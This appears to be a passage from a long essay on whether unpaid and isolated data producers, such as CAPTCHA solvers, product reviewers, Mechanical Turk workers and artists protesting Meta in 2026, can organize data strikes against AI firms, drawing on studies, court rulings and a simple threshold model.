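Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) reports that reCAPTCHA switched from text to pictures from Google's Street View project in 2012, as programs became good at reading distorted words. In 2014, Google introduced a second version, in which most visitors only tick a box while the system analyzes their behavior (Google, 2014). Visitors who fail that check must pick out all the pictures that match a clue, such as those of cats or turkeys. The two-word method also works with pictures. A test can include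 some photographs whose contents the system knows, to check the visitor, and others it can't identify, to collect labels.

### How much time people have spent

Estimates of the time people spend on CAPTCHAs come from multiplying the number of tests by the seconds each one takes, and they vary greatly with the assumptions. Von Ahn and colleagues estimated that people typed more than 100 million CAPTCHAs of all kinds every day, which would take hundreds of thousands of hours. The Hustle's *reCAPTCHA* gives about 500,000 hours a day, based on 200 million tests at ten seconds each.

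The figure for reCAPTCHA alone was much lower at first. The Christian Science Monitor's *reCaptcha* (2009) reported that web users were providing about 3,000 hours of free labor a day "in 10-second bursts" and correcting more than 10 million words. These numbers are inconsistent, because ten million ten-second bursts would take almost 28,000 hours. Either the hours are too low by a factor of about nine or the word count is too high.

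Searles and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the time people have spent solving reCAPTCHAs, 819 million hours. They assumed that people had solved 100 million a day since 2009. Five years of the text version, at 9.8 seconds per test, comes to 497 million hours, and nine years of the second version, at 3.53 seconds per test, comes to 322 million. At $7.50 an hour, that is $6.1 billion in unpaid wages.

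The 3.53 seconds comes from Searles and colleagues' own study, in which more than 3,600 people, mostly students at the University of California, Irvine, solved over 9,000 reCAPTCHAs while creating accounts or recovering passwords. These participants were probably faster than most people. The number of tests per day is much less certain, since it comes from a 2010 web page and Searles and colleagues held it constant for the whole period. They think the number has most likely grown, which would make their total too low.

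However, the total probably overestimates data labor. Only about a fifth of the tests in the second version involved pictures. At about ten seconds each, they account for roughly 190 million of the 322 million hours. In the text version, one of the two words was there only for security. Searles and colleagues also valued the labels at up to $32.3 billion, using Google's prices for data labeling. That calculation treats every test as a separate label, although the text version needed answers from at least two people for most words. Pixel Envy's *ReCAPTCHA and Touch Faith* found the evidence for the study's financial figures lacking. It noted that the study's even larger estimate of Google's gains from tracking cookies, $888 billion, was nearly half of the company's revenue since it bought reCAPTCHA.

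Whatever the correct total is, each person's share is very small. Someone who solved one picture test every day for a year would spend about an hour on it, worth less than $8 at the wage Searles and colleagues used. Few people would join an organization, let alone start one, to recover $8 a year.

### Whether the answers still train AI

A strike by CAPTCHA solvers would make sense only if someone still needed their answers. Manuel Blum, a computer scientist who had worked on the system with von Ahn, told Scientific American in 2008 that he expected only "a few good years" from it before computers could read the words themselves (*If You Use the Web, You May Have Already Been Enlisted*). Programs later solved picture tests too. Searles and colleagues cite one that passed 70.8% of reCAPTCHA's picture tests in 2016 and another that passed 85% in 2020. Researchers also found that Google's own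 image-recognition service could solve them.

Google now denies using the answers as labels. The forum post *Research Findings* reproduces the company's 2024 statement to The Register, a technology news site, that the pictures in reCAPTCHA's second version are "all pre-labeled and user input plays no role in image labeling". The statement adds that most websites have moved to the third version, which scores visitors invisibly. Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that since April 2, 2026, Google has processed reCAPTCHA data only on behalf of the websites that use the service. Google may use the data to provide and maintain the service and keep its security effective, but not for its own purposes.

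Outsiders can't fully check these statements because Google doesn't disclose how reCAPTCHA works, as Pixel Envy points out, though it also notes that there is no evidence of the data being misused. The denial is also plausible because programs can already recognize the pictures well. In 2026, CAPTCHA answers therefore probably have little or no value for training general AI models, and Li and colleagues' example is a much better fit for the period when Google was still using them to transcribe books.

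Visitors may still be performing another kind of data labor. Records of their behavior help Google's reCAPTCHA distinguish people from programs, and Google charges websites that use it heavily. Invisible scoring gives visitors no test to refuse, so they could withhold these records only by blocking the software or staying off the site.

### What refusing costs, and who notices

Refusing a CAPTCHA usually means losing access to whatever it protects. The students in Searles and colleagues' study needed an account for their courses, so they had to continue. In an earlier study, many participants gave up, possibly because the accounts were only mock-ups. People may therefore be willing to refuse a CAPTCHA when they don't need what it protects.

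Avoiding Google altogether can make things worse. Android Authority (2026) reports that reCAPTCHA now requires Android phones to have a recent version of Google's background software. This is a serious problem for people who have removed that software, since they may need to pass reCAPTCHA on sites unrelated to Google. Google is also testing a check in which visitors make hand gestures in front of a webcam, with picture and audio tests for anyone who can't.

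Some people still refuse to solve CAPTCHAs. In the comments on the forum post, one person says they often close the tab when a CAPTCHA appears, and another suggests giving a wrong answer and then leaving. Google cannot tell either protest from impatience or error. The site loses a visitor, while Google loses one of many millions of answers. The owner of a busy website has more influence because she can replace reCAPTCHA with a competitor's test for all her visitors at once.

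Many solvers don't know there is anything to protest. The Christian Science Monitor wrote in 2009 that most people were unaware of their contribution, although it cited no survey. Li and colleagues rate completing a reCAPTCHA low on legibility, at least for people who don't know its background, and consider awareness a precondition for any organized refusal.

Awareness could also make people more cooperative. Von Ahn and colleagues reported that users complained less about reCAPTCHA than about other CAPTCHAs, partly because some were glad to help digitize books, and cited the many blog posts that praised it. People may be less glad to improve a company's image recognition. Searles and colleagues' figures have also appeared in several news outlets and a video with almost 200,000 views, so some people may now believe they are supplying labels that Google says it no longer collects.

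### Rojas-Lozano v. Google

A class action can partly get around Olson's problem. One person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, and a lawyer may pay the costs in the hope of a share of the award, so the others don't have to contribute or even know about the case. Gabriela Rojas-Lozano of Massachusetts brought such a case for people who had solved reCAPTCHAs. When she signed up for Gmail in 2014, she had to type two words. She argued that Google profited from users' transcriptions without telling them what the second word was for, and so got free labor by deception. Some of the transcriptions were for paying customers such as the New York Times, and others improved Google Books and Google Maps.

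The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc.* (2016), dismissed the case without allowing her to amend it. Google's terms of service ruled out her claim under Massachusetts law. Her claims under California law failed for several reasons:

- She didn't say what the prompt had told her, or that she would have refused to type the second word if she had known its purpose. Her lawyer admitted that he had never asked her. The judge thought it defied common sense that anyone would give up a free email account over this.
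- She had lost nothing that the law recognized. In the judge's words, "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage", and a reasonable consumer wouldn't expect payment for a few seconds of typing.
- She wasn't Google's employee, and she cited no law that entitled other people to wages for typing one word in return for a free service.
- One of the consumer protection laws she relied on covered only goods and services, and the court held that reCAPTCHA was neither. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016), expected other companies to cite this part of the ruling in their defense.

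The judge weighed a few seconds of one person's time against a free email account, rather than all solvers' combined time against Google's total gain. A large group's claim is hardly worth making unless the time and gains are added up. The ruling concerns one complaint with particular weaknesses, and a plaintiff who could show that she would have refused to type the second word might do better. But such a plaintiff would be hard to find, because typing the word took only seconds and refusing meant going without the account.

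### Reviewers and their readers

Product reviewers face fewer obstacles than CAPTCHA solvers. They know they are contributing, because they decide to write and can see their reviews on the site. Most can stop without losing anything. They also have a more obvious grievance, since a review can take half an hour to write and contain knowledge that its author got by buying the product.

Reviewers are less likely to know what else happens to a review after a site publishes it. Someone who reviewed a vacuum cleaner in 2015 could not have expected a company to train a chatbot on her review. Amazon began showing AI-written summaries of customer reviews in 2023, and in 2024 it announced Rufus, a shopping assistant trained partly on those reviews. A reviewer can see the summaries on product pages, but she can't see whether an AI firm has used her review for training.

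A strike by a few reviewers would hardly change the summary of a popular product's reviews. A summary based on four reviews could change completely if one disappeared, so reviewers of new or obscure products are harder to replace, but they are also scattered over thousands of product pages.

A strike by reviewers would also hurt other buyers and small manufacturers before it hurt the shop or an AI firm. Reviewers write mostly for other buyers, who would lose warnings about faults such as a leaking kettle. Small manufacturers would find it harder to show that an unfamiliar product was good. The shop would suffer only if enough customers lost confidence and went elsewhere, and an AI firm that had already copied the old reviews might not notice for months. If conscientious reviewers stopped while sellers kept paying for praise, the remaining reviews would also become less reliable. Someone who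 reviews products to help strangers therefore has a good reason not to join.

### Jeung v. Yelp

Reviewers have also sued for pay. *Yelp Customer Reviewers Sue to be Paid like Regular Employees* (Niland, 2013) describes a class action against Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses. The plaintiffs complained that Yelp paid some writers while encouraging others to work for "liquor, food, badges, trinkets, and titles". They argued that this broke labor law and unjustly enriched Yelp.

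The federal court that later heard the reCAPTCHA case ruled on such claims in *Lily Jeung et al v. Yelp Inc* (2015). Three reviewers said Yelp had hired them as writers, told them how to write and controlled their schedules, and that it had fired two of them. The judge concluded that "hired" meant they had opened accounts, as any member of the public could, and "fired" meant Yelp had closed those accounts. In his view, they were at most volunteers, and US wage law doesn't cover people who work for their own purposes or pleasure without expecting pay. Yelp's profit from advertising next to the reviews did not necessarily mean the reviewers were working for Yelp. He dismissed the complaint but gave them 20 days to submit a better one, though he doubted they could.

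The two rulings leave CAPTCHA solvers and product reviewers without a wage claim. The court treated a solver's contribution as too small to pay for and a reviewer's as freely given. A reviewer's freedom to stop should help her bargain, but in court it counted against her because it made her look like a volunteer.

The perks that the Yelp plaintiffs complained about are selective incentives in Olson's sense, except that they reward people for continuing to write. Yelp has long invited its most active reviewers to parties, where they can meet each other. Losing these reviewers would probably hurt the site most. But Yelp controls the invitations, so the reviewers best placed to organize a strike would also lose the most by joining one.

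### Whether reviewers have acted together

There appears to be no documented case of product reviewers jointly withholding reviews to pressure an AI firm, though a small protest could easily have gone unrecorded. Vincent and colleagues cite research on people who stopped writing reviews because they were dissatisfied with a site's opaque algorithms. This affects the data much as a data strike would, but these people seem to have stopped individually. Vincent and colleagues' example of people who stopped contributing together comes from Reddit.

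Reviewers have protested together over other matters. In 2013, Goodreads, a book review site, began deleting reviews that discussed authors' behavior, and many members objected publicly and posted reviews that deliberately broke the new rule. Goodreads members can befriend one another and join discussion groups, so they were much better connected than people who review products on a shopping site. They also had no money to gain. Olson's account, which he thought fitted economic interests best, gives little reason to expect such a protest, while Li and colleagues' emphasis on shared identity fits it well.

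### The two groups compared

| | CAPTCHA solvers | Product reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Awareness** | Many probably don't know that they produce data | They know that they are contributing, but often not how AI firms use it |
| **Cost of stopping** | Losing access to a site or account | Usually nothing; perks or followers for a few |
| **Means of contact** | None through the task | Public profiles, and groups or events on some sites |
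| **Shared identity** | Almost none | Weak among occasional reviewers, stronger among regular ones |
| **Replaceability** | Any other visitor will do, and often a program | High for popular products, lower for new or obscure ones |

Li and colleagues claim that isolated producers can easily stop producing data, which is true of most reviewers but not of most CAPTCHA solvers. They also claim that the lack of a shared identity prevents these producers from organizing. This is harder to assess for solvers, because the other obstacles would be enough to prevent it. A shared identity would also be hard to build around solving CAPTCHAs, since almost everyone does it and nobody does it by choice.

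Reviewers are a better test because they know they are contributing and are free to stop, and some already think of themselves as reviewers. The Goodreads protest suggests that they can act together when they know one another and care about the issue. On a shopping site, reviewers can see each other's names but often have no way to write to each other. Even if they could, a campaign for payment would also face Olson's problem, because each reviewer would gain so little from it.

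## How people who work alone have been organized

Li and colleagues propose connecting isolated producers and fostering a sense of community among them. The best evidence on whether this can work comes from paid data workers, especially those on Amazon Mechanical Turk, because researchers have followed their attempts to organize and in one case built a website to help them. Independent artists, who also mostly work alone, protested together in late 2026 against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Each group has an occupation in common, unlike CAPTCHA solvers and most product reviewers.

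### How Mechanical Turk workers find one another

Mechanical Turk gives a worker no way to contact all the others, so workers meet elsewhere. In 2015, *We Are Dynamo*, by Salehi, Irani and colleagues, described several forums where workers told each other about well-paid tasks, compared clients and taught newcomers. *Voices of Workers* reports that a Reddit forum had more than 80,000 members by September 2021, and cites estimates of over 100,000 active workers on Mechanical Turk.

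The forums don't connect every worker. Ming Yin and colleagues paid more than 10,000 workers to report whom they communicated with, and published a map of these connections in 2016. A large share seemed to work independently, but a substantial network linked the rest. Clients can't see this network because they receive only a finished task and an identification number from each worker.

Many of the ties within a forum are probably weak. *Voices of Workers* examined 26 discussions about journalists and news coverage that took place on the Reddit forum over six years. Only five accounts took part in more than one of them. Regulars may have avoided that subject, but the forum's 80,000 members clearly don't all know each other.

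The forums worked well when members raised money together or each emailed a client separately. One worker told Salehi and colleagues that his or her forum had raised about $200 to give a struggling family's little girl a Christmas. Nobody objected, and each gift helped, however few people gave. The forums had more trouble when members had to agree on something or share a burden, as they would in a strike.

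Workers on the same site are also competitors. In the discussions about journalists, some feared that stories of exploitation would scare clients away, and that favorable stories would attract more workers to a limited supply of tasks. Others felt misquoted in past interviews or wanted payment for their time. Workers can therefore see a campaign that depends on publicity as a threat, even when it is meant to help them.

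### Turkopticon

Clients on Mechanical Turk can reject finished work without paying for it, and the site offered workers no way to rate clients in its early years. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman asked workers about their daily concerns, compiled the answers into a "Workers' Bill of Rights" and then built Turkopticon, a browser add-on through which workers review clients. Workers browsing tasks see others' ratings of each client, including how fairly the client judges work and how promptly it pays.

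Turkopticon lets workers withhold labor from bad clients without organizing a strike. A worker who loses a day's pay posts a warning, and later workers decide for themselves whether to take the risk. They don't need to know one another, agree on demands or stop work on the same day. Workers benefit immediately from reading the reviews, but they can do so without ever writing one.

The tool works less well against Amazon or against an AI firm that buys the finished labels. It helps workers choose between clients, but they can avoid Amazon only by leaving Mechanical Turk. Workers also use bad ratings to punish clients for how they treat workers, which may have nothing to do with how anyone later uses the data. Product reviewers could in theory build a similar tool to compare review sites, but few would consult it, because most have no pay at stake.

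### A year of fieldwork

Salehi and colleagues wanted to help workers take action that requires them to agree. They spent more than a year reading forums, running surveys and talking to over 100 workers by email, chat and private message. Most of those workers thought a union was impractical. New people joined every day, and some left within days or weeks. A worker's dealings with a client could last a few minutes. Many workers had chosen the work for its independence and doubted that a single organization could speak for them.

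Amazon could also suspend a worker's account, cutting off what might be their main income. Workers worried that clients would blacklist anyone seen as an agitator, and some thought higher wages would drive clients away. These fears have little to do with shared identity, since even people who already thought of themselves as fellow workers had good reasons to keep quiet.

The researchers and a group of workers then designed Dynamo, a website for planning joint action. It had to keep out people who weren't Mechanical Turk workers, but without learning who its members were:

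1. The researchers posted a task on Mechanical Turk that only workers with more than 100 approved tasks could accept.
2. A worker who accepted it received a registration code that worked once. The researchers kept no record connecting the code or the new account to her worker number.
3. She picked a randomly generated screen name, such as "light_dragonfly", which was unrelated to her name on any forum.
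4. She could then propose an idea in 140 characters or fewer and vote on other people's. An idea became a campaign once it had 25 votes in favor and more votes for than against.

The new names also helped with conflict among the workers. Members of different forums disagreed about what made a good worker, and some of their quarrels had grown into feuds between whole forums, which workers called "mega-drama". On Dynamo, a worker could answer an argument without knowing that it came from a rival forum. Salehi and colleagues had worried that anonymity would waste workers' existing ties, but members of the same forum kept discussing Dynamo in private, so they kept those ties and had some protection from old grudges.

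Strong ties within each forum had made it harder for workers to cooperate across forums, so more contact would not necessarily have helped. Dynamo's designers succeeded partly by hiding workers' identities. This complicates the remedy that Li and colleagues propose.

### The two campaigns

In Dynamo's first six months, 470 workers registered. They discussed 22 ideas, two of which became campaigns. The other ideas included a history of Mechanical Turk, a rival site run by workers, and an end to the CAPTCHAs they had to solve between tasks, at least for workers who had completed more than 10,000.

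Dynamo's first campaign responded to an academic experiment that had harmed many workers. Shortly before Dynamo opened, a researcher had put fake reviews into Turkopticon, and workers who relied on the ratings spent days finding out who was responsible. A university ethics board had approved the study. Workers wrote guidelines for academics who use Mechanical Turk, on matters such as fair pay and privacy. Drafting them and running the first signature drive took just over a month. In total, 171 workers and 45 researchers signed, and some researchers began mentioning the guidelines in their tasks.

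In the second campaign, workers wrote letters to Jeff Bezos, then the head of Amazon, to show that they were people who deserved respect and open communication. The idea received 50 votes. The organizers raised $60 to advertise it on Mechanical Turk through a task that paid workers to take a three-minute break and read about Dynamo. Twenty-one workers posted letters publicly, and others may have written privately. The Guardian and several other news organizations covered the campaign. One organizer reported that two people had received personal replies and that the organizer had "even got action" on a request.

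Neither campaign involved withholding work or data. The guidelines put pressure on academics, who were unusually sensitive to it because they need ethics boards to approve their studies and don't want a reputation for mistreating participants. Such guidelines are less of a threat to an AI firm that buys image labels through an intermediary.

The group was also small. Even if the estimate of 100,000 active workers is too high by half, the 171 who signed were well under 1% of the total. That was enough people to produce credible guidelines, because readers judge guidelines mostly by their content, but too few for a strike by people as easy to replace as the phone reviewers in the earlier worked example.

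### Stalling and friction

Both campaigns nearly failed, and Salehi and colleagues attribute this to stalling and friction. A campaign stalls when people see that activity has slowed and become less willing to spend time on the campaign, which slows it further. Friction is criticism and ill feeling directed at the campaign, often from newcomers or people who had been silent until then.

Work on the guidelines stalled after the initial anger passed. Several workers had volunteered to lead, but weeks later the document was half finished and full of notes marking what was missing. The project survived because one worker spent 20 hours completing the first draft. The letter campaign had produced only six letters after weeks of discussion, and its organizer concluded that nobody was interested.

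Friction over the guidelines arose when a worker who had been involved earlier returned and found that the draft gave advice on asking workers to download software, a request Amazon's rules forbade. The worker was disappointed with this passage and went on to criticize the whole document. Some critics of the campaigns threatened to withdraw their support and urge their forums to do the same, which would have broken the alliance between forums.

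Reducing either stalling or friction tends to increase the other. Someone can end a long debate by making a decision, but people who disagree with it will be annoyed. In one case, Salehi and colleagues proposed deleting a disputed section so that the work could move on, and the person who had written it objected. If organizers instead wait until everyone is satisfied, the campaign loses momentum. Friction can also cause stalling, because people who expect criticism stop proposing anything.

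The researchers found four practices that helped. The first was to set deadlines for debates. Two workers had argued heatedly about the software passage, and a deadline gave them a reason to look for wording both could accept. Participants could dispute the date, but they generally respected it once they had agreed on it.

The Dynamo team also acted without waiting for consensus, while promising to reverse anything that people disliked. Near the end of the drafting, nobody had written the section on what to do when a researcher broke the guidelines, so the team drafted three template emails. Some workers were angry because they thought the templates limited their options. The team backed down on the claims that had caused offense, and the section got written. The promise to reverse changes had to be explicit. When a team member edited the guidelines without inviting others to undo her changes,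 a worker who disliked them hesitated to undo them for fear of offending someone, even though the software made that easy.

Third, the team showed people how the work could plausibly succeed. It arranged for a major academic blog to publish the guidelines, which gave the drafters a definite goal. For the letters, the team consulted a journalist, whose enthusiasm and advice revived the campaign. The team then emailed everyone who had voted for the idea and set a date for handing over finished letters.

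Finally, when someone criticized a campaign in general terms, the team restated the complaint as they understood it and proposed a specific change, often as a yes-or-no question. Some critics accepted the proposal, while others rejected it but came up with a solution they liked better. One worker feared that the letters would attract lawmakers' attention and endanger the whole business, so the team invited him to help edit the campaign's goals and write a letter of his own.

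Besides the website, all of this required people who knew the workers, followed the arguments every day and were willing to take the blame when something went wrong. Salehi and colleagues call this work "the labor of action" and accept that some of it can't scale. An organizer could perhaps read every complaint from a few hundred workers, but not from a million product reviewers.

The study doesn't establish how much each practice contributed. It had no version of Dynamo without deadlines, for example, to use as a comparison, and the people who judged the practices had also used them. But it does give good reason to doubt that a message board alone would organize isolated producers. The workers already had message boards, and Dynamo added protection from retaliation and a small team with the time and grant money to keep the work going.

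### What became of Dynamo

Amazon later closed the client account the researchers used to give out registration codes, which made it much harder for new workers to join. Because workers come and go so quickly, a group that can't recruit will soon shrink.

Dynamo's best feature, its way of checking that members worked on Mechanical Turk, was also its weakness because it depended on Amazon. Only Amazon knew for certain who the workers were, so the easiest check was to post a task on Mechanical Turk, which Amazon could stop at any time. The organizers could have asked established members to vouch for new ones, but then someone would have known who the new members were. People who organize against a platform while relying on it to identify one another will usually face a similar choice. The problem would be worse for reCAPTCHA solvers, since Google holds the records of who solved what and has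 no reason to share them.

### Associations of data workers

Other paid data workers have formed more conventional organizations, with names, officers and public demands. In May 2023, more than 150 people who worked on AI systems and content moderation for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT, mostly through outsourcing companies, voted in Nairobi to create the African Content Moderators Union. Kenyan data labelers launched the Data Labelers Association in early 2025. Its concerns include low pay, the lack of proper contracts, psychological support for people who handle disturbing material, and platforms that close workers' accounts without explanation. In April 2025, content moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance, also in Nairobi.

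Many of these workers were never strictly isolated. Content moderators at an outsourcing company may share an office, a manager and a bus home. Labelers who work from their own laptops through online platforms are more like Mechanical Turk workers, but those in Nairobi live close enough to one another to meet. They also have a national labor law and courts to appeal to. A Mechanical Turk worker may have colleagues in dozens of countries and no obvious place to meet them.

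Organizing has sometimes raised wages. In early 2023, after a campaign with the Alphabet Workers Union, thousands of U.S. contractors who rated the quality of Google's search results got raises from around $10 an hour to around $14. They won a much larger gain than Dynamo's members ever did, from a company whose work supports some of the most valuable products in the world.

The reprisals that Mechanical Turk workers feared are a real danger. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook content in Nairobi for the outsourcing company Sama, lost his job in 2019 after leading an effort to organize his colleagues. Sama denied punishing him for organizing. In 2025, GlobalLogic, another outsourcing company, laid off more than 200 people who had evaluated Google's AI products. Some of them believed the company was retaliating because workers had complained about pay and conditions, and two filed complaints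 with the US labor board. The layoffs could have had other causes, and some workers also thought they had been training a system that would replace them.

A company can also leave the country. In March 2024, Remotasks, a labeling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly stopped operating in Kenya. There is no sign that it left because of organizing, but any association of Kenyan labelers faces the risk that its members' tasks will suddenly move to another country. Because they can be replaced, well-connected workers are limited in what they can demand, just as phone reviewers are. A global alliance is a sensible response, but it brings back the problem of getting distant strangers to act together.

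These organizations mostly bargain over wages and working conditions. Their members sell their labor by the hour or the task, and the client usually owns the labels once it has paid for them. The members therefore have little say over which models a company trains on their data or how much it earns from those models. An unpaid forum member who keeps the copyright in her posts may have a stronger claim to such a say than a unionized labeler.

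### The artists' blackout of Meta

Painters, photographers and potters usually have no employer. Many work alone and sell through Instagram and Facebook. Their dispute with Meta in October and November 2026 was closer to a data strike than anything on Dynamo, because the protesters withheld what they normally gave the platform.

The dispute began with Meta's new terms for business accounts, under which account holders would have authorized the company to "index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" websites associated with their accounts, without payment (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026, *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping*, Associated Press). For an artist, those websites could include her portfolio and her online shop. The terms would have let Meta use "any content from such domains, web pages, or URLs" for purposes that included developing, improving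 and training its products (quoted in Cole, 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*).

Meta denied that it planned to scrape news sites. It said the update to its terms was meant to get accurate information about products for sale, which it would use in advertisements and recommendations. In mid-October, it removed the word "train" and restricted the permitted uses to advertising and business products. According to a Nieman Lab report quoted in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026), legal experts thought the revised text still allowed broad scraping.

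Artists already had reasons to be angry. A CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram* (2026) describes Matty Burnham, a British watercolor artist who found an impersonator making AI versions of his paintings and offering them on fake profiles, including on Facebook and Instagram. The New York artist Andrew Scott confronted someone who admitted using his work as the starting point for AI videos, one of which had 50 million views. The imitator unfollowed him and kept going. Product reviewers whose work ends up in a chatbot rarely see the result so clearly or lose sales to it.

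Megan Wimberley, founder of the Oklahoma organization Cowgirl Artists of America, called for a "Meta blackout". 凤凰网's *AI仿作播放5000万次，Meta条款风波下艺术家用删除账号投票* (2026), a Chinese account of CNN's reporting, dates her call to October 22 and the pause in posting to October 30 through November 6. Other artists followed. It is unclear how many took part, so nobody can say how much less artwork reached Meta that week.

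The blackout withheld new Instagram and Facebook posts, whereas the new terms concerned outside websites. Meta could already train AI models on public posts from both platforms, and a week without new posts left all the old ones in place. The blackout therefore probably had little value as a data strike. It made more sense as a protest, because the artists were also business customers whose pages bring visitors and advertising money to Meta.

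Meta did postpone the terms, twice. The order of events matters for deciding why:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| **Mid-October** | Nieman Lab publishes legal experts' warnings; Meta drops the word "train" |
| **October 22** | Wimberley calls for the blackout |
| **October 23** | Meta moves the start of the terms from October 30 to November 20 |
| **October 28** | A Norwegian court temporarily suspends the terms |
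| **October 30** | The blackout begins; the UK competition regulator announces an investigation |
| **November 2–5** | News reports and Meta's notice put the terms on hold indefinitely |
| **November 6** | The blackout ends |

Meta first postponed the terms one day after Wimberley's call and a week before anyone was due to stop posting. *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* (Rijo, 2026) links the delay to complaints that publishers and advertisers had made to competition authorities in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Meta told Reuters that it wanted more time to explain the changes. It postponed the terms again during the blackout, but also within days of the Norwegian ruling and the British announcement. *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely* (Hutchinson, 2026) had reported the second delay by November 2, three days before the date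 CNN gives.

The timing therefore doesn't prove that the blackout caused either delay. InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram через використання їхніх робіт* (2026) attributes both to pressure from the creative community, but the legal pressure explains them at least as well. The artists may still have contributed, because a threatened protest can work before it starts, and Cole describes an outcry from ordinary users as well as journalists. But Meta would have had much less reason to stop if it had faced only the artists.

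In the Norwegian case, 180 media companies had the support of a trade association whose newspapers account for about 97% of the country's circulation. The companies had lawyers and a claim under competition law, and they persuaded a court that Meta dominated its market and that the terms were unreasonable. They didn't have to withhold anything. Cowgirl Artists of America could call for a week of silence, but it could not speak for a comparable share of artists.

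The delay also had a limited effect because Meta's existing terms stayed in force. Those for advertisers already let the company crawl their websites, including for training, according to *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026). An artist who had once paid to promote a post might already have agreed to much of what she was protesting.

Some artists left anyway. Wimberley was deleting all her Meta accounts in late November. Samantha Waldron, who runs a photography studio in Wisconsin, deleted her Facebook pages, turned her Instagram business account into a personal one and removed most of her posts, and said she was relieved. Nicole McKay of the Guild of Artists and Artisans said that others had to choose between protecting their work and keeping their customers. The artists who depended most on Meta may have had the strongest complaint against it but been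 least able to act on it.

### Whether an occupation can replace a community

A shared occupation can give people who work alone much of what they need to speak collectively. Mechanical Turk workers had a name for themselves and a practical reason to visit a forum, since a good tip could be worth several dollars that day. There they also learned who else had a grievance. People in Olson's latent groups usually lack a private benefit like this that could support joint action. Artists had guilds and associations long before the dispute with Meta, and one founder's call could spread through them within a week.

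A shared occupation helps less when the plan is to withhold data. Members of an occupation compete for the same tasks or customers, so each may gain if the others stop. A worker who refuses badly paid labeling, for example, leaves more of it for someone else. Income from the work gives people a reason to organize, but they lose more of it the longer they refuse. This may be why the Mechanical Turk campaigns produced documents and letters, and why the artists announced in advance when their blackout would end.

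Occupations also vary in how much they resemble communities. Kenyan moderators who eat lunch together have ties that a labeler working alone at night lacks. Artists know one another by name, and their names are part of what they sell, so Dynamo's anonymity would have been useless to them. Li and colleagues' advice to foster a sense of community seems most promising for people who already share a livelihood and have some regular contact, and who mainly need protection and an organizer.

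Product reviewers are a borderline case. Someone who earns commissions by reviewing cameras has colleagues and rivals and might well join an association, but someone who reviews a kettle once a year has no colleagues or rivals in reviewing.

People who solve CAPTCHAs have nothing similar to build on. Nobody trains for it, looks for better-paid CAPTCHAs or needs advice from a more experienced solver, so solvers would have no reason to return to a forum about it. The exceptions are people in low-wage countries whom companies pay to solve CAPTCHAs in bulk for clients who want to get past websites' defenses. They can dispute their pay with an employer. The workers on Dynamo who wanted fewer CAPTCHAs had a similar complaint, because each CAPTCHA between tasks took up working time. They could raise it together because they were already Mechanical Turk workers whose job the CAPTCHAs interrupted.

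## The social cost of withholding while peers carry on

Members of an established community already have regular contact, familiar names and some trust, which organizers of Mechanical Turk workers spent months trying to build. Li and colleagues argue that these same ties give a member something to lose by stopping while the others carry on. They illustrate this "social cost" but don't define it or break it into parts. The parts matter because a striker can lose several things and regains only some of them when her peers join her.

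### What counts as a social cost

The social cost of withholding data while peers carry on is the loss of ties, standing or shared work. The most obvious loss is of ties and an audience. Someone who stops posting in a gardening forum gets no more replies, misses the news and jokes, and after a few months is a stranger to the newer members. If her friends all stop in the same week, she misses much less.

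She may also damage work she shares with others. A Wikipedia editor who stops maintaining a set of articles about rivers leaves her share of the work to her co-editors, and may return to find that someone has rewritten the articles badly. This loss is harder to classify, because if all the editors stop together, nobody rewrites her articles but they go out of date.

Disapproval from peers can discourage or encourage striking. Peers who carry on may feel that a striker has let them down. Once a strike becomes popular, the strikers may think less of anyone who carries on, which pushes people to join.

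Other losses can discourage a striker without being social costs. A simple test is whether the loss shrinks when her peers stop too.

| Loss from withholding | If peers withhold too | Can isolated producers face it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Ties and audience** | Shrinks | Rarely, though some reviewers have followers |
| **Damage to shared work** | Shrinks in part, but neglect may get worse | No |
| **Disapproval from peers who carry on** | Shrinks | Rarely |
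| **Income** | Stays | Yes, if the work is paid |
| **Use of a service** | Stays | Yes, as when someone refuses a CAPTCHA |
| **Harm to other users** | Usually grows | Yes, as when shoppers lose warnings about a product |

A conscientious member may worry about harm to other users even if every friend she has is on strike.

### A model of one person's decision

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how these costs interact. Suppose that a share x of a person's peers are withholding data. If she withholds too, it costs her

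c + s(1 − x).

Here c is her private cost, such as lost pay or inconvenience, and s is what she would lose socially if she stopped while every peer carried on. If she carries on instead, it costs her

t × x,

where t is the disapproval she would face if every peer were on strike. She withholds when that is the cheaper choice, which happens when

x > (c + s) / (s + t).

The right-hand side is her participation threshold, the share of peers who must be withholding before she joins. If c is 1, s is 8 and t is 4, the threshold is 9/12, or 75%.

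| Share of peers withholding | Cost of withholding | Cost of carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 9 | 0 |
| **25%** | 7 | 1 |
| **50%** | 5 | 2 |
| **75%** | 3 | 3 |
| **100%** | 1 | 4 |

If everyone in the community faces these social costs, both no strike and a full strike are stable outcomes. When nobody is on strike, the first person to stop would face a cost of 9 instead of 0. When everybody is on strike, anyone who went back would face a cost of 4 instead of 1. A strike joined by a clear majority can still collapse. At 60% participation it does, because each striker faces a cost of 4.2 and would face only 2.4 by going back.

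For isolated producers, s and t are both zero. Withholding costs c and carrying on costs nothing, so if c is even slightly above zero, nobody joins. This holds whether 1% or 99% of the others have stopped. Isolated producers avoid the social cost, but in the model they also have no reason to care how many others take part.

Friendship alone doesn't sustain a strike. If s is 8 but t is zero, the threshold is 9/8, which is more than 100%. The members' ties make it harder to stop first but give nobody a reason to stay out once the others have stopped. A strike by everyone holds only if the strikers' disapproval (t) outweighs the private cost (c). The model is somewhat too pessimistic here, because a person who keeps posting after her friends have gone has few people left to talk to, which would have the same effect as a higher t.

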